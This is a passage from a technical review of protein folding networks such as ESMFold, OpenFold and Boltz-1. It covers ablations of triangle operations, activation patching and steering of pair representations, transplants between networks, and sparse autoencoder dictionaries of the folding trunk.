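A final linear map converts $y_{ij}$ into the update. The network computes $g$, $x$ and $v$ from the pair vectors, and $h$ is a learned filter that depends only on how far apart $j$ and $k$ are in the sequence. For W2 and W11 with W4 as the third residue, the sum uses $z_{2,4}$, $z_{4,2}$ and the offset of 7 between W4 and W11. It never uses $z_{4,11}$ or $z_{11,4}$, so this term is the same whether W4 and W11 touch or are far apart. Moradzadeh and colleagues call this update a triangle operation because it involves three positions, but it can't compare the three sides of a triangle in one step.

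They put TriHyena into RF3, an AlphaFold3-style predictor, and trained three versions from scratch under identical conditions. All had 48 blocks and between 352 and 356 million parameters. The scores are lDDT on 1,206 held-out structures:

| Pair operations in each block | Proteins | Protein–protein interfaces | Protein–ligand interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and triangle attention | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
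| Multiplication and TriHyena | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena only | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

Replacing triangle attention did not measurably lower the score, which agrees with Pairmixer's results. Replacing triangle multiplication as well lowered the score by about 2% for single proteins, but by 13% for protein-protein interfaces and 9% for protein-ligand interfaces.

Moradzadeh and colleagues point out two possible causes of the interface loss besides the missing third edge. They trained on crops of 256 tokens and tested on up to 1,100, which may be harder for a filter that learned only short offsets. The offset between residues in different chains also depends on the physically meaningless order in which the user lists the chains. All the networks were trained on a shortened schedule, and their low interface scores make it hard to say how large the gap would be after full training.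 The swap covered only the main trunk, so any triangle operations in RF3's alignment module stayed in place.

In Genie2, a network that generates new protein backbones, the multiplicative updates are the only triangle operations. Moradzadeh and colleagues replaced all five with TriHyena, and 94% of designs were usable, compared with 91% before. The designs were about as diverse (0.77 against 0.79). A generator has more freedom than a predictor, since it can produce any plausible structure instead of a particular one. They also mention La-Proteina, a generator whose main versions have no triangle updates. Its designs improved when its developers added multiplicative updates.

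### Doing without a pair representation

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed the pair representation altogether. The model takes residue vectors from the three-billion-parameter ESM-2, as ESMFold does, but passes them through standard transformer blocks. It starts from random atom positions and moves them towards a structure over many steps. Its attention still computes scores for pairs of residues in each block, but the network doesn't store a vector for any pair.

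These are the mean TM-scores on two standard test sets, with 183 proteins from CAMEO and 70 from CASP14, the 2020 round:

| Network | Triangle operations | Alignment | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | yes | no | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

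ESMFold is the closest comparison because it uses the same language model as SimpleFold. The largest SimpleFold scored slightly lower than ESMFold on CAMEO and slightly higher on CASP14, though their CASP14 medians were identical at 0.792. AlphaFold2's large lead on CASP14 can't come from triangle operations alone, since ESMFold has them too. AlphaFold2's use of a multiple sequence alignment is a more likely reason.

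SimpleFold had large advantages in size and data. Its best version has three billion parameters in addition to ESM-2's. Wang and colleagues trained it on roughly nine million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. Most of the others were predictions by AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, which both have triangle operations. Other predictors also learn from predicted structures, but usually from fewer of them. SimpleFold therefore shows that a network without triangle operations can learn to reproduce much of the output of networks that have them, but not that it could have learned as much from experimental structures alone. When Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter version on different amounts of data, accuracy tended to improve as they added predicted structures.

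The training data might also include predicted structures of the test proteins or their close relatives, since a date cutoff on experimental structures doesn't exclude predictions.

SimpleFold is at a disadvantage in these tests because it is trained to generate a range of possible structures, while the tests compare each prediction with a single structure. When other researchers adapted ESMFold to generate structures in a similar way, its scores fell to 0.818 on CAMEO and 0.627 on CASP14, both below those of the largest SimpleFold. This comparison is also imperfect, because the adapted network began as an ordinary predictor.

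SimpleFold comes much closer to ESMFold's performance than the Transformer of Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues does to the Pairformer's. The two comparisons differ in data, size, input and training objective, so they don't contradict each other. Updating pair vectors improved accuracy considerably when the Pairformer and the Transformer were trained on the same data, while SimpleFold came close to ESMFold without pair vectors, but with far more data and a large language model. Pair updates may mainly reduce the number of examples a network needs, but testing this would require training both kinds of network on datasets of several sizes.

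SimpleFold also has less need for an operation that makes distances consistent, because it works with atom positions at every step, and distances between actual positions are always consistent.

### Dependence and necessity together

Removing triangle attention has largely similar effects in trained and retrained networks. Trained OpenFold loses little without it on most proteins, and retrained versions of Boltz-1 and RF3 do about as well without it. The exceptions are small networks with short training and possibly some interfaces.

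Experiments on trained and retrained networks give different results for multiplication. Trained OpenFold depends on it heavily for some proteins, and its multiplicative updates can be enough for most predictions when they are the only link between pairs. But in the short retraining runs, lDDT did not differ between removing multiplication and removing triangle attention, and RF3 lost only 0.012 on single proteins when TriHyena replaced both. So a trained network can depend on an operation that a new network could mostly replace. The evidence that multiplication is hard to replace is strongest for interfaces.

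A trained network's dependence on the pair transition doesn't establish that the transition is necessary. Skipping it ruins OpenFold's predictions, but when Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues halved its width in a small Pairmixer and retrained, the lDDT stayed at 0.71. Halving is a milder change than removal, though, and no one appears to have retrained a trunk without any pair transition.

The effect of removing both triangle operations depended on what replaced them. With no replacement and no retraining, OpenFold failed on most proteins. Retrained trunks in which pairs could still exchange information along rows and columns lost between 0.01 and 0.05 in lDDT, and the Transformer, whose trunk has no pair updates, lost 0.08. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differed, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting pairs exchange information at all,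 and a smaller part from matching the sides of triangles.

None of these retraining studies measured whether the predicted distances satisfy the triangle inequality. A network without triangle operations could be accurate because it learned consistent distances in another way, or because its diffusion module corrected inconsistent ones. The Pairformer, Pairmixer and the Transformer would make a good test, since all three have a distogram head and were trained on the same data. Researchers could count violations in the heads' average distances without training a probe, and compare the count with the number that random errors of the same size would produce. If the Transformer's distances were as consistent as the others', triangle operations in the main trunk would not be necessary for consistency.

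## Patching, steering and transplanting pair representations

Removing an operation disrupts all the later blocks that rely on its output. Researchers can run a more specific test by leaving every operation in place, changing selected vectors during a prediction, and checking whether the structure changes to match. Lu and colleagues did this in ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, and turned helices into hairpins, or the reverse, in a large minority of attempts. In ESMFold and OpenFold, changes to the single representation worked only in the first few blocks, while changes to the pair representation worked from about block 20.

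### Moving a hairpin into another protein

Activation patching needs a donor protein with one motif and a target protein with the other:

1. Run the donor and store its single and pair representations at every block.
2. Align the two motifs at their turns and choose a region of 15 to 20 residues.
3. Run the target, and at one or more blocks overwrite its vectors in that region with the donor's.
4. Let the remaining operations run as usual, then use DSSP to check the predicted structure for the donor's motif.

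Suppose the donor contains the hairpin fragment, and the target has two helices joined by a turn at positions 101 to 112. A pair patch replaces the target's $z_{102,111}$ with the donor's $z_{2,11}$, and does the same for every other pair within the region. The target's amino acid sequence stays the same.

Lu and colleagues used 100 helical targets and 100 targets with hairpins, and drew ten donors for each motif from a pool of about 130,000 regions, which gave about 10,000 swaps. When they overwrote the region's vectors in both representations with the donor's in all 48 blocks, about 40% of the swaps produced the donor's motif. The others probably failed in part because the vectors linking the region to the rest of the target still came from the target's own fold.

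In ESMFold, patching ESM-2 or the structure module rarely produced hairpins. Replacing the target's amino acids with the donor's before the run also produced them less often than patching the trunk, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the trunk's vectors carry information beyond the sequence. The network computes each vector from the whole donor protein, so a patch can transfer a fold that depends partly on donor residues outside the patched region.

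### One block at a time

Lu and colleagues took the roughly 4,000 swaps that had worked in all blocks and patched one representation at one block to find out when the network's prediction of a helix or a hairpin becomes fixed. They call changes to the single representation "sequence patches."

They also filtered out implausible structures. For each predicted backbone, they used the program ProteinMPNN to design eight new sequences, then predicted each sequence's structure. They kept the backbone if the best match had a TM-score of at least 0.5. The last column of the table gives the effective blocks after filtering.

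| Network | Patch | Highest success rate | After filtering | Effective blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | sequence | 40% | 35% | 0–6 |
| ESMFold | pair | 25% | 22% | 19–42 |
| OpenFold | sequence | 41% | 34% | 0–7 |
| OpenFold | pair | 34% | 24% | 18–43 |
| Boltz-1 | sequence | 15% | 7% | 0–3 |
| Boltz-1 | pair | 35% | 33% | 3–47 |

Boltz-1's pair window covers almost the whole trunk, probably because its single representation stops updating the pairs after the alignment module (blocks 0 to 3). In ESMFold and OpenFold, the target's own residue vectors keep updating the pairs and can overwrite an early pair patch.

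The pair window therefore seems to show when a change can persist, which may be later than when the information first appears. Khire and colleagues could rebuild a rough fold from OpenFold's pair vectors by block 9, but pair patches become effective only around block 18.

Selecting swaps that had already worked with every block patched had only a small effect on the peak success rate. Across all swaps, sequence patches in ESMFold peaked at 36.8%. If 40% of swaps belong to the selected group and succeed at most 40% of the time, the others must succeed at least 35% of the time. Many swaps that fail when every block receives donor vectors therefore work with a single patch, which suggests that patching every block often fails because it disrupts the prediction. The quality checks also support this explanation. In OpenFold, 67% of structures had an unbroken chain after patching in every block,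 compared with 90% after a single patch and 97% with no patch.

### How information reaches the pair vectors

Sequence patches could work early because the network copies information from residues into pairs at that stage. To test this, Lu and colleagues measured how far a sequence patch at block 0 moves the pair representation from the target's normal state towards the donor's:

$$\alpha = \frac{(z_P - z_T)\cdot(z_D - z_T)}{\lVert z_D - z_T\rVert^2}$$

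Here $z_T$ is the target's normal pair representation, $z_D$ is the donor's and $z_P$ is the patched one. The interpolation coefficient $\alpha$ is 0 for the target's state and 1 for the donor's, but it ignores differences perpendicular to the line between them. If the target is at (0, 0), the donor at (4, 0) and the patched state at (3, 5), then $\alpha$ is 0.75, even though the patched state is further from the donor than the target is.

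After a sequence patch at block 0, ESMFold's pair representation moved most of the way towards the donor's within about ten blocks. When Lu and colleagues froze the sequence-to-pair pathway in blocks 0 to 10, the shift did not happen. After a pair patch at block 0, the pair representation returned towards the target's normal state.

They then switched the pathway off for 15 blocks at a time. Hairpins almost disappeared when this window started between blocks 0 and 7, and formed at the usual rate when it started after block 12. A window starting at block 7 leaves the first seven blocks intact, so those blocks alone don't transfer enough information. OpenFold gave similar results. In Boltz-1, hairpins recovered once the window started after block 4, but this was inevitable because later blocks don't have the pathway.

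From these results, Lu and colleagues propose that folding happens in two stages, with early blocks writing chemical information about residues into the pair vectors and later blocks turning it into distances and contacts. The architecture partly fixes this order, since ESMFold's pair vectors encode only chain offset until they receive information from the residues. But the architecture doesn't explain why ESMFold and OpenFold write most of this information so early, since both can write it in every block. In 1,000 varied proteins, the sequence-to-pair updates were largest at block 2 in both networks. The size of an update doesn't show how much the prediction depends on it, but the freezing experiments suggest that the early updates matter.

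### Charge and hydrophobicity

To identify some of the chemical information, Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the single representation that separates positively from negatively charged residues. They averaged the vectors of each amino acid type over 200 helical proteins and then computed

$$v_{\text{charge}} = \frac{\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}}{\lVert \bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\rVert}$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the mean of the averages for lysine, arginine and histidine, and $\bar s_{-}$ is the mean for aspartate and glutamate. To imitate oppositely charged facing residues, like E5 and K8, in a protein with two helices joined by a turn, they added $3\sigma\, v_{\text{charge}}$ to the residues of one helix and subtracted it from the other, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of residues along the direction.

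Steering a window of 15 early blocks produced hairpins in up to 20% of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1. With random directions of matched size, the median peak hairpin rate was at most 0.2%. Steering both strands of an existing hairpin toward the same charge moved them about 10 Å farther apart, while steering two helices toward opposite charges brought them closer together.

A push of $3\sigma$ is larger than the step from a neutral residue to a charged one, which is at most about $2\sigma$ if a quarter of residues are charged and positive, neutral and negative residues are equally spaced along the direction. In the first version of the study, Lu and colleagues noted that proteins begin to collapse as the charge push grows, possibly because the vectors leave their normal range. But the response to charge doesn't depend entirely on extreme inputs. In proteins of up to 40 residues,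 a push of about $0.4\sigma$, well within the normal range, was enough to move the strands.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also capture other differences between these amino acids. The network could also have learned that strands with opposite charges tend to pair in known structures, rather than computing electrostatic forces.

Lu and colleagues built a hydrophobicity direction in the same way, using only uncharged amino acids. Many helices have a hydrophobic (water-avoiding) side facing the protein's interior and a polar side facing the surrounding water. In 500 helical targets, they steered the hydrophobic side towards polar and the polar side towards hydrophobic. The share of originally hydrophobic residues exposed to water rose from 23% to 66% in ESMFold, 62% in OpenFold and 47% in Boltz-1, while exposure of the originally polar side fell. Late-block and random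 steering had no such systematic effect. Charge and hydrophobicity steering change structures in different ways, so the early blocks evidently use more than one chemical property.

### Pushing strands together

The later stage should respond to distance. The linear distance probes reach an R² near 0.9 in late blocks, and their weights give a direction $\hat w$ along which the predicted distance increases. For each pair of residues that would face each other in a hairpin, Lu and colleagues moved both pair vectors the opposite way:

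$$z'_{ij} = z_{ij} - 20\sigma\,\hat w$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of pair vectors along $\hat w$. The push was applied over windows of ten blocks and worked best from the middle of the trunk onwards. The table shows success rates and structural quality for both kinds of steering. A chain counts as intact if no neighbouring alpha carbons are more than 4.2 Å apart. A structure counts as free of clashes if at most two pairs of non-neighbouring atoms are within 2 Å of each other.

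| Network | Intervention | Hairpins formed | Chain intact | Free of clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | none | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| ESMFold | charge | 20% | 72% | 68% |
| ESMFold | distance | 18% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenFold | none | 0% | 97% | 80% |
| OpenFold | charge | 20% | 77% | 65% |
| OpenFold | distance | 17% | 80% | 68% |
| Boltz-1 | none | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| Boltz-1 | charge | 8% | 95% | 83% |
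| Boltz-1 | distance | 16% | 92% | 75% |

Distance steering failed to produce a hairpin in more than 80% of cases, and a third of ESMFold's structures had broken chains.

The direction of the push matters, not just its size. When Lu and colleagues pushed the other way, the chosen residues moved apart by 10.86 Å on average, compared with 0.20 Å for a push in a random direction. Keeping the overall size of the pair representation constant gave almost the same result, 10.85 Å.

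But judging by the probe, the push is far larger than it needs to be. Moving a vector by $1\sigma$ along $\hat w$ changes the predicted distance by one standard deviation of the probe's predictions. With an R² of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 8 Å in the true distances, that is about 7.6 Å. One such step would lower a helical distance of 13.5 Å to 5.9 Å, close to the 5.5 Å typical of facing strands. Twenty steps would lower it to −138 Å, and Lu and colleagues appear to repeat the push in each of the ten blocks.

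No pair in a normal prediction has a vector like this. If pair vectors varied equally in all 128 directions, their typical distance from the average vector would be about $11\sigma$, so the push would be almost twice that. The network may need such a large push because it also reads distance along directions that the probe doesn't use, or because the many unchanged pairs counteract the edit. A dose–response curve like the one for charge would show whether smaller pushes have any effect.

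Steering also doesn't show that the network normally relies on a direction. Jedryszek and colleagues found that adding a helix direction to Boltz-1's single representation raised the share of helix in its structures by 0.039, and adding a coil direction raised the share of coil by 0.061. Removing those directions changed the shares by at most 0.004. Nonlinear probes could still recover secondary structure after a similar removal, so the network may have used the remaining information. Lu and colleagues don't report a test that removes the distance direction from the pair vectors.

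### Contacts between distant parts of the chain

Hairpins involve residues close together in the chain, but Lu and colleagues also patched pairs of segments with a median of 132 residues between them. The target's segments started 24.5 Å apart on average, while the donor's were in contact. Pair patches replaced only the vectors linking one segment to the other. A patch succeeded if it brought the intended residues within 8 Å of each other.

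| Change to the target | ESMFold | OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair patch, donor segments in contact | 46% | 52% | 73% |
| Sequence patch, donor segments in contact | 48% | 55% | 12% |
| Random pair change of the same size | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Pair patch, donor segments not in contact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The random changes succeeded mostly by shrinking the whole protein. They reduced its radius of gyration, a measure of overall size, by 2.4 to 3.2 Å, while pair patches from donors in contact reduced it by at most about 0.4 Å. After these patches, 79% to 87% of the new contacts between the segments matched the donor's, compared with 12% to 19% after random changes.

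This result is stronger evidence than distance steering that the pair vectors control geometry, because each inserted vector comes from a real prediction and so is within the network's normal range. Their combination with the target's other vectors is still unusual. The result also shows that the rest of the network can move other parts of the protein to fit a new contact, but not which operations do this.

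Larger motifs were harder to transfer. Lu and colleagues patched four-stranded sheets into proteins of 400 to 600 residues. Pair patches greatly increased the amount of strand, but produced the intended arrangement in only 21% to 28% of cases. A score based on secondary structure alone would not have shown that the arrangement was usually wrong.

### Changing every pair vector at once

The pair representation also affects the overall size of the predicted structure. Lu and colleagues multiplied the entire pair representation by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module (the diffusion module in Boltz-1). Larger factors gave more expanded structures. The mean distance between residues changed by about 20 Å over this range in OpenFold, 15 Å in ESMFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1. Scaling the single representation had no detectable effect.

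As a control, they compared rescaling with random noise of the same size. Rescaling changed the mean distance by 6.89 Å and noise changed it by 0.05 Å. Noise should increase some distances and reduce others, so its effect on the mean could be small even if it damaged the structure. Rescaling the single representation had no effect, but this is also hard to interpret because AlphaFold2's structure module begins by layer-normalising both inputs, which cancels any common factor applied before it.

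Scaling before the trunk has a less predictable effect. In *Biasing Conformational Sampling in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 via Pair Representation Scaling*, Suzuki and Amagasa (2026) multiplied the pair vectors by a constant before the Pairformer for 86 proteins, each with two known structures. Sampling over a range of constants raised the share of known structures that AlphaFold3 reproduced to within 2 Å, from 0.60 to 0.73. But similarity to a known structure did not change steadily with the constant in any of the proteins. Noise of matched variance ruined AlphaFold3's predictions but did little harm to Boltz-2's, so tolerance of unusual pair vectors varies between networks. Scaling after the Pairformer made the sampled structures less varied.

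Lee, Kalicki and colleagues (2026), in *ConforNets*, trained a more flexible edit for OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold3. The edit replaces every pair vector $z_{ij}$ with $Wz_{ij} + b$, using the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for all pairs. If $W$ were fixed at the identity, the edit would just steer every pair along $b$. They trained it to move predictions towards known structures and compared four places to apply it. The table gives the mean error in ångströms after one step of the diffusion module, as used in training, and after the full 200 steps.

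| Edited vectors | One step | Full prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, before the Pairformer | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| Pair, after the Pairformer | 1.79 | 3.40 |
| Single, before the Pairformer | 4.14 | 4.41 |
| Single, after the Pairformer | 2.31 | 9.84 |

Edits made to the pair representation after the trunk fitted the single step well but failed more often in the full prediction. Lee and colleagues suggest that these edits exploit shortcuts in the diffusion module. Passing an edited pair representation through the trunk seems to make it more usable, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the triangle operations from those of the pair transition.

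The edits can also transfer between proteins. Lee and colleagues trained them on the active state of one GPCR, a type of receptor in cell membranes, and applied them to others in the family. The chance that at least one of five predictions came within 2 Å of the active state rose from 24% to 79%. For kinases, a family of enzymes, the same approach raised the success rate for an inactive state from 6% to only 23%. At least some directions in the pair vectors therefore have similar effects in related proteins.

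### Transplants between networks

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the three networks represent pairs in similar ways. They ran two networks on the same proteins and looked for a linear map from one network's pair vectors to the other's. First they whitened both sets, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then they found the rotation $R$ that best aligned them:

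$$P = \Sigma_A^{-1/2}\, R\, \Sigma_B^{1/2}$$

$\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, and $P$ converts vectors from network A to network B. On held-out data from middle and late blocks, the map from OpenFold to ESMFold had an R² of about 0.9, and the map from Boltz-1 to ESMFold about 0.75. Shuffling which pairs corresponded eliminated the alignment.

Some of this similarity would arise even if the networks worked quite differently, because all three are trained with a linear head that reads distances from the final pair vectors, and they usually predict similar structures. A useful baseline would be the R² that predicted distance and chain separation achieve alone.

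The converted vectors also worked as patches. In ESMFold's late blocks, single-block pair patches produced hairpins in up to about 22% of cases with ESMFold's own donor vectors, 15% with OpenFold's and 10% with Boltz-1's. A separate comparison used the same cases for each receiving network. The table gives the peak success of foreign vectors as a share of the receiving network's own peak:

| Donor | Into ESMFold | Into OpenFold | Into Boltz-1 |
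|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | – | 33% | 20% |
| OpenFold | 75% | – | 25% |
| Boltz-1 | 52% | 37% | – |

The linear maps between ESMFold and OpenFold are about equally good in both directions, so alignment quality doesn't explain why transfer into ESMFold works much better than transfer into OpenFold. Lu and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry.

Transfers worked more often when they bypassed the receiving trunk. Lu and colleagues took predictions in which an intervention had already produced a hairpin, converted the final pair representation, and passed it to another network's structure or diffusion module. Between 65% and 78% of the hairpins remained. For 200 proteins on which the networks disagreed, the resulting structures resembled the donor network's prediction more than the receiving network's own.

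The protein 1d20 shows that a trunk can undo a transplant. ESMFold predicts its experimental fold, while OpenFold predicts a different one. Inserting ESMFold's pair representation into OpenFold at block 24 or earlier barely changed the result. Inserting it at block 28 raised agreement with the experimental distances from 0.54 to 0.98. OpenFold's later blocks could use the correct fold, but its earlier blocks replaced it with the fold OpenFold normally predicts.

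A transplant can also make a network more certain without making it more accurate. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) inserted AlphaFold3's final pair vectors from an almost perfect prediction into unrelated, poorly predicted proteins. The distogram head's distributions became sharper, with entropy falling by 0.268 on average. But this head processes each pair's vectors separately, so vectors from a confident prediction should give confident distances in any protein. The experiment doesn't test whether those distances are right for the new protein.

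### Averaging the pair vectors of four networks

If different networks' pair vectors are compatible, combining them might improve predictions. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, tested this with AlphaFold3, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, which all predict complexes of several molecules. They trained small nonlinear networks $f_m$ to convert each pair vector from one model to another, then averaged all four:

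$$\bar z_{ij} = \tfrac14\Big(z_{ij} + \sum_{m=1}^{3} f_m\big(z^{(m)}_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ comes from the model whose diffusion module produces the structure, and $z^{(m)}_{ij}$ comes from the others. On 170 interfaces between antibodies and their targets, the share of acceptable predictions rose from 48% to 62% with Protenix's diffusion module, from 52% to 63% with ESMFold2's, and from 59% to 68% with OpenDDE's. Choosing the structure with the highest confidence from 100 samples across the four separate models gave 61%.

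Averaging sometimes made predictions worse. With OpenDDE's diffusion module, the success rate on complexes held together by a small molecule fell from 32% to 27%. Still, the gains in other cases show that a diffusion module can use geometric information computed by other networks, including for complexes that its own trunk gets wrong. Jang and colleagues found larger gains when the other models' pair vectors differed more from the receiving model's.

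### Conflicts that remain after the trunk

A patching experiment in *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* bears more directly on geometric consistency. The paper compares Boltz-1's representations of proteins without a bound molecule (apo) and with one (holo). Binding often changes the shape of a protein's backbone. If the trunk fully computed this change, its pair vectors within the protein would be consistent with those between the protein and the bound molecule.

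Patching between apo and holo runs indicated that the trunk does not fully resolve the change. The two groups of vectors still impose partly inconsistent constraints when they leave the trunk, and the diffusion module reconciles them. The pair representation can therefore contain geometric conflicts even after 48 Pairformer blocks with triangle operations. This is evidence against taking "enforce" literally, though the triangle operations may still reduce such conflicts.

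None of these interventions isolates the triangle operations. A successful patch shows that later parts of the network respond to pair vectors, whichever operation created them. The closest evidence comes from varying the hairpin patches in ESMFold. Patches limited to pairs within the target region stopped working near the end of the trunk, but patches that also covered pairs linking the region to the rest of the protein worked up to the last block. Lu and colleagues suggest that the narrower patches need several more blocks to spread the change to neighbouring pairs.

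Triangle operations could do this spreading, and in Boltz-1's Pairformer they are the only operations that pass information between pairs. Researchers could test their role by patching a hairpin into Boltz-1 at a middle block and bypassing the triangle operations in all later blocks. They would also need to bypass the same operations in unpatched proteins to measure how much bypassing damages predictions in general. If unpatched proteins still folded normally, but the patched hairpin failed to form and the neighbouring pairs kept their old distances, that would be direct evidence that triangle operations adjust other distances to fit a changed one.

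## Sparse dictionaries of the folding trunk

Probing and steering both start from a property researchers choose, such as distance or charge. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Several groups have trained SAEs on protein networks, but only Liu and colleagues appear to have trained them directly on a folding trunk's pair vectors. Most of the features they found track geometry. No published dictionary separates what the triangle updates write to the pair vectors from everything else in them.

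### How a TopK autoencoder rewrites a vector

Liu and colleagues use the TopK design described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of language models. For an activation vector $x$, with the average over the training data already subtracted, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

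The ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. Each entry of the code $h$ corresponds to one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat x$. Older designs kept the code sparse by penalising the sum of its entries, which also shrank entries that should have been large. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active features directly.

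With $k = 16$, the autoencoder expresses the 128 numbers of $z_{2,11}$ in the hairpin as a sum of at most 16 feature directions. One feature might respond to facing residues in antiparallel strands and another to pairs nine positions apart. The autoencoder doesn't label the features, so researchers have to name each one by looking at which inputs activate it.

Pair vectors make this harder because their number grows with the square of the chain length. Liu and colleagues collected 95 million residue vectors from 500,000 proteins, an average of 190 residues each. The same proteins have at least 18 billion pair vectors, but the team trained the pair dictionaries on only 4.8 million of them, from 967 proteins. An unusual fold may therefore hardly appear in the training data.

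Pair features are also harder to interpret. Databases such as UniProt annotate residues, so researchers can check residue features against them, but they have to compute relations between residues from structures. A feature active on $z_{2,11}$ might reflect W2 alone, W11 alone or their separation along the chain, rather than a spatial relation between them.

### The first step: the language model

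*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, March 2025) extended the method to the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which feeds ESMFold. It trained SAEs at layers 18 and 36 on 10 million sequences.

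Parsan and colleagues then tested whether the dictionary preserved what ESMFold needs. They gave ESMFold only the reconstructed final layer of ESM-2, removed the other layers, and compared the predicted backbones of 17 CASP14 proteins with experiment:

| Input from ESM-2 | Mean error (Å) |
|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 |
| Final layer only | 2.9 |
| Final layer, reconstructed by the SAE | 3.2 |
| None | 15.1 |

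The reconstruction left average accuracy almost unchanged, but the structures predicted from the reconstructed layer differed from those predicted from the original layer by 3.1 Å on average (standard deviation 4.4 Å). Some individual predictions must therefore have changed considerably.

In a case study, researchers turned down a feature associated with hydrophobicity, which increased the water-accessible surface of myoglobin, an oxygen-storing muscle protein, by 31.5%. The surface still grew when they edited only the ESM-2 vectors and gave ESMFold the correct sequence. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe might do the same job. Their dictionaries also cover representations only up to the trunk's input, so they can't show what the trunk computes.

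### Dictionaries at five blocks of ESMFold

Liu and colleagues moved the method into the trunk in October 2026. They trained separate dictionaries on the single and pair representations after blocks 0, 12, 24, 36 and 47:

| | Single | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | 1,024 | 128 |
| Features per dictionary | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Active features per vector | 16 | 16 |
| Training vectors | 95 million | 4.8 million |
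| Training proteins | 500,000 | 967 |
| Passes over the training data | 10 | 25 |

The reconstructions explain 86–90% of the variance in held-out vectors from the single representation. Using 128 active features instead of 16 raises this to 97–99%, but Liu and colleagues chose the sparser code because it is easier to interpret.

They report no such figure for the pair dictionaries. The closest evidence is that a linear probe predicts distance from the pair code about as well as from the original vectors, so the code keeps distance but could lose other information, such as the relative rotation of two residues. Sixteen active features should describe a vector of 128 numbers more easily than one of 1,024, so the pair reconstructions may well be good. Running the structure module on reconstructed pair vectors, as Parsan and colleagues did with ESM-2, would show whether anything important is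 missing.

Liu and colleagues justify training new dictionaries by comparing ESM-2's residue vectors with the trunk's. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same residues in a similar pattern:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' vectors for the same residues, with column averages subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. It averaged 0.14 between ESM-2 layers and trunk blocks, and 0.65 between trunk blocks.

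This difference doesn't measure how much the trunk computes. CKA between ESM-2's final layer and block 0 is only 0.23, so most of the change occurs in the projection into the trunk and the first block. A general linear map, unlike a rotation, can lower CKA without removing information. The comparison also covers only residue vectors, since ESM-2 has no pair representation.

The depth at which a pair feature appears is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues took the pair vectors from the last of four passes, so a contact feature at block 0 doesn't show that the network computes contacts in its first block. They found that recycling hardly changes ESMFold's representations, but they tested this only on the single representation, so the finding doesn't resolve the problem for pair features.

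### Naming the features

Liu and colleagues had a language model label the features they count as alive, 5,595 of the single representation and 2,972 of the pair representation. These make up about 14% of the 61,440 entries in the ten dictionaries.

The pipeline for residue features is adapted from Simon and Zou. The language model is given the residues that activate a feature most, with their secondary structure, exposure to water, number of contacts and UniProt annotations. For a pair feature, it is given a few example pairs and summary statistics of the activating pairs, such as median distance, median chain separation and the most common combination of secondary structures. The model must then say what the feature encodes, and the prompt includes a warning against assuming that the answer is geometric.

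They classify 91% of the pair labels as geometric, compared with 57% of the single labels. Contact and burial count as geometric, while side-chain chemistry and position in the sequence do not. They exclude secondary structure, functional sites and disulfide bonds, which fit neither group. The 91% is therefore out of 2,622 pair features, and geometric features make up about 80% of all labelled pair features.

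To check whether the wording of the questions caused the difference, they swapped the two questions for a subset of features and kept the descriptions the same:

| Features | Geometric under own question | Geometric under swapped question |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 91% | 99% |
| Single | 57% | 32% |

With the pair question, the share of single features labeled geometric fell by 25 percentage points. The question therefore can't explain why the pair labels are more geometric, but the labels do depend heavily on which question is asked.

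A language model that reads mostly geometric measurements will also tend to give geometric labels, and the control does not test for this simpler bias. It changed the question but kept the same description of the pair feature, which consists largely of distances, separations and secondary structure. Giving the model descriptions of randomly chosen pairs would show how often it produces geometric labels when there is no feature to find.

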